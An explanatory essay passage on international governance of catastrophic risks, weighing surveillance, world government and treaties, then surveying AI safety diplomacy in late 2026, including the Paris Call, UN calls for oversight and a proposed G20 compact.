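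The remedy depends on who could cause the disaster. To guard against bombs that anyone could make, Bostrom considers surveillance in which everyone would wear cameras and microphones, with AI monitoring them for suspicious behaviour. If only governments could build the bombs, nobody would need to watch ordinary people, but some authority would need the power to stop every government from using them.

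Bostrom acknowledges that such powers could help a tyrant rule forever. In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan guessed that a totalitarian world government had a 5% chance of arising within a thousand years and lasting at least another thousand. He lowered this to 0.1% if the number of countries never fell, and raised it to 25% if only one country remained.

On those guesses, a world government would not be worth creating even if it removed all of Ord's one-in-six risk, assuming the tyranny would be as bad as extinction. It would be worth creating if the same risk returned every century, because humanity would otherwise have only a 16% chance of surviving for a thousand years. The answer depends on how long the danger lasts, as in MacAskill and Assadi's example of a world government.

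Treaties carry much less of this risk, partly because countries can leave them. A member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty can withdraw on three months' notice, which makes the treaty weaker against countries that cheat but also stops anyone from using it to rule the world. One compromise would give an international body the right to inspect weapons laboratories and data centres while its members kept control of their own armies. This body could expose a country that cheated, but it would depend on its members to punish that country.

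### AI diplomacy in November 2026

Governments are still far from giving an international body powers like these over AI. In September, leading executives brought together by President Trump signed an agreement that *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (The Brussels Times, 2026) describes as mainly about self-regulation. On 9 November, President Macron hosted a meeting in Paris that produced a broader but still voluntary declaration, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security.

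The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments as signatories: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. It also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, and says others can still sign. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026) reports that the US Treasury Secretary joined the discussions, but that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

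Developers who signed the Paris Call promised to disclose known risks and to build ways of shutting down their models, including during training and internal use. They also promised to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". Governments promised safe channels for whistleblowers, and all signatories agreed to share warnings of serious incidents. The declaration sets no deadlines, penalties or common limits on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacks means of enforcement. Its aims also vary slightly between published versions. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes verification among the areas that need urgent results, while the Canadian version leaves it out.

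In a race between two countries, who stays out of an agreement matters more than who signs it. If a promise covers OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or any Chinese developer, the companies that keep it have reason to fear falling behind. Sharing information about incidents could still help, because a government that learns how dangerous a model is may slow down for its own sake.

Two weeks later, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres asked UN members to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). The next day he told the Security Council that this meant common baselines for the most advanced systems and common methods of verifying risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A Secretary-General can't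 require any of this, and Guterres leaves office at the end of December, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), so someone else will have to see it through. But many more leaders now raise concerns about AI at their annual UN gathering, with 135 doing so in 2026 compared with three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

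On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out its four aims. People should be able to control AI and intervene when it goes wrong, developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and AI should serve the public and stay out of the hands of criminals. The compact has no text or signatories yet. The G20 includes the United States and China, the two countries whose AI race matters most, but G20 declarations are not legally binding and any member can block one.

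Weak agreements sometimes lead to strong ones. The Vienna Convention of 1985 required no cuts in the chemicals that destroy ozone, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. The UN climate convention of 1992 set no binding limits on emissions either, and 34 years later the world's carbon dioxide emissions are still rising.
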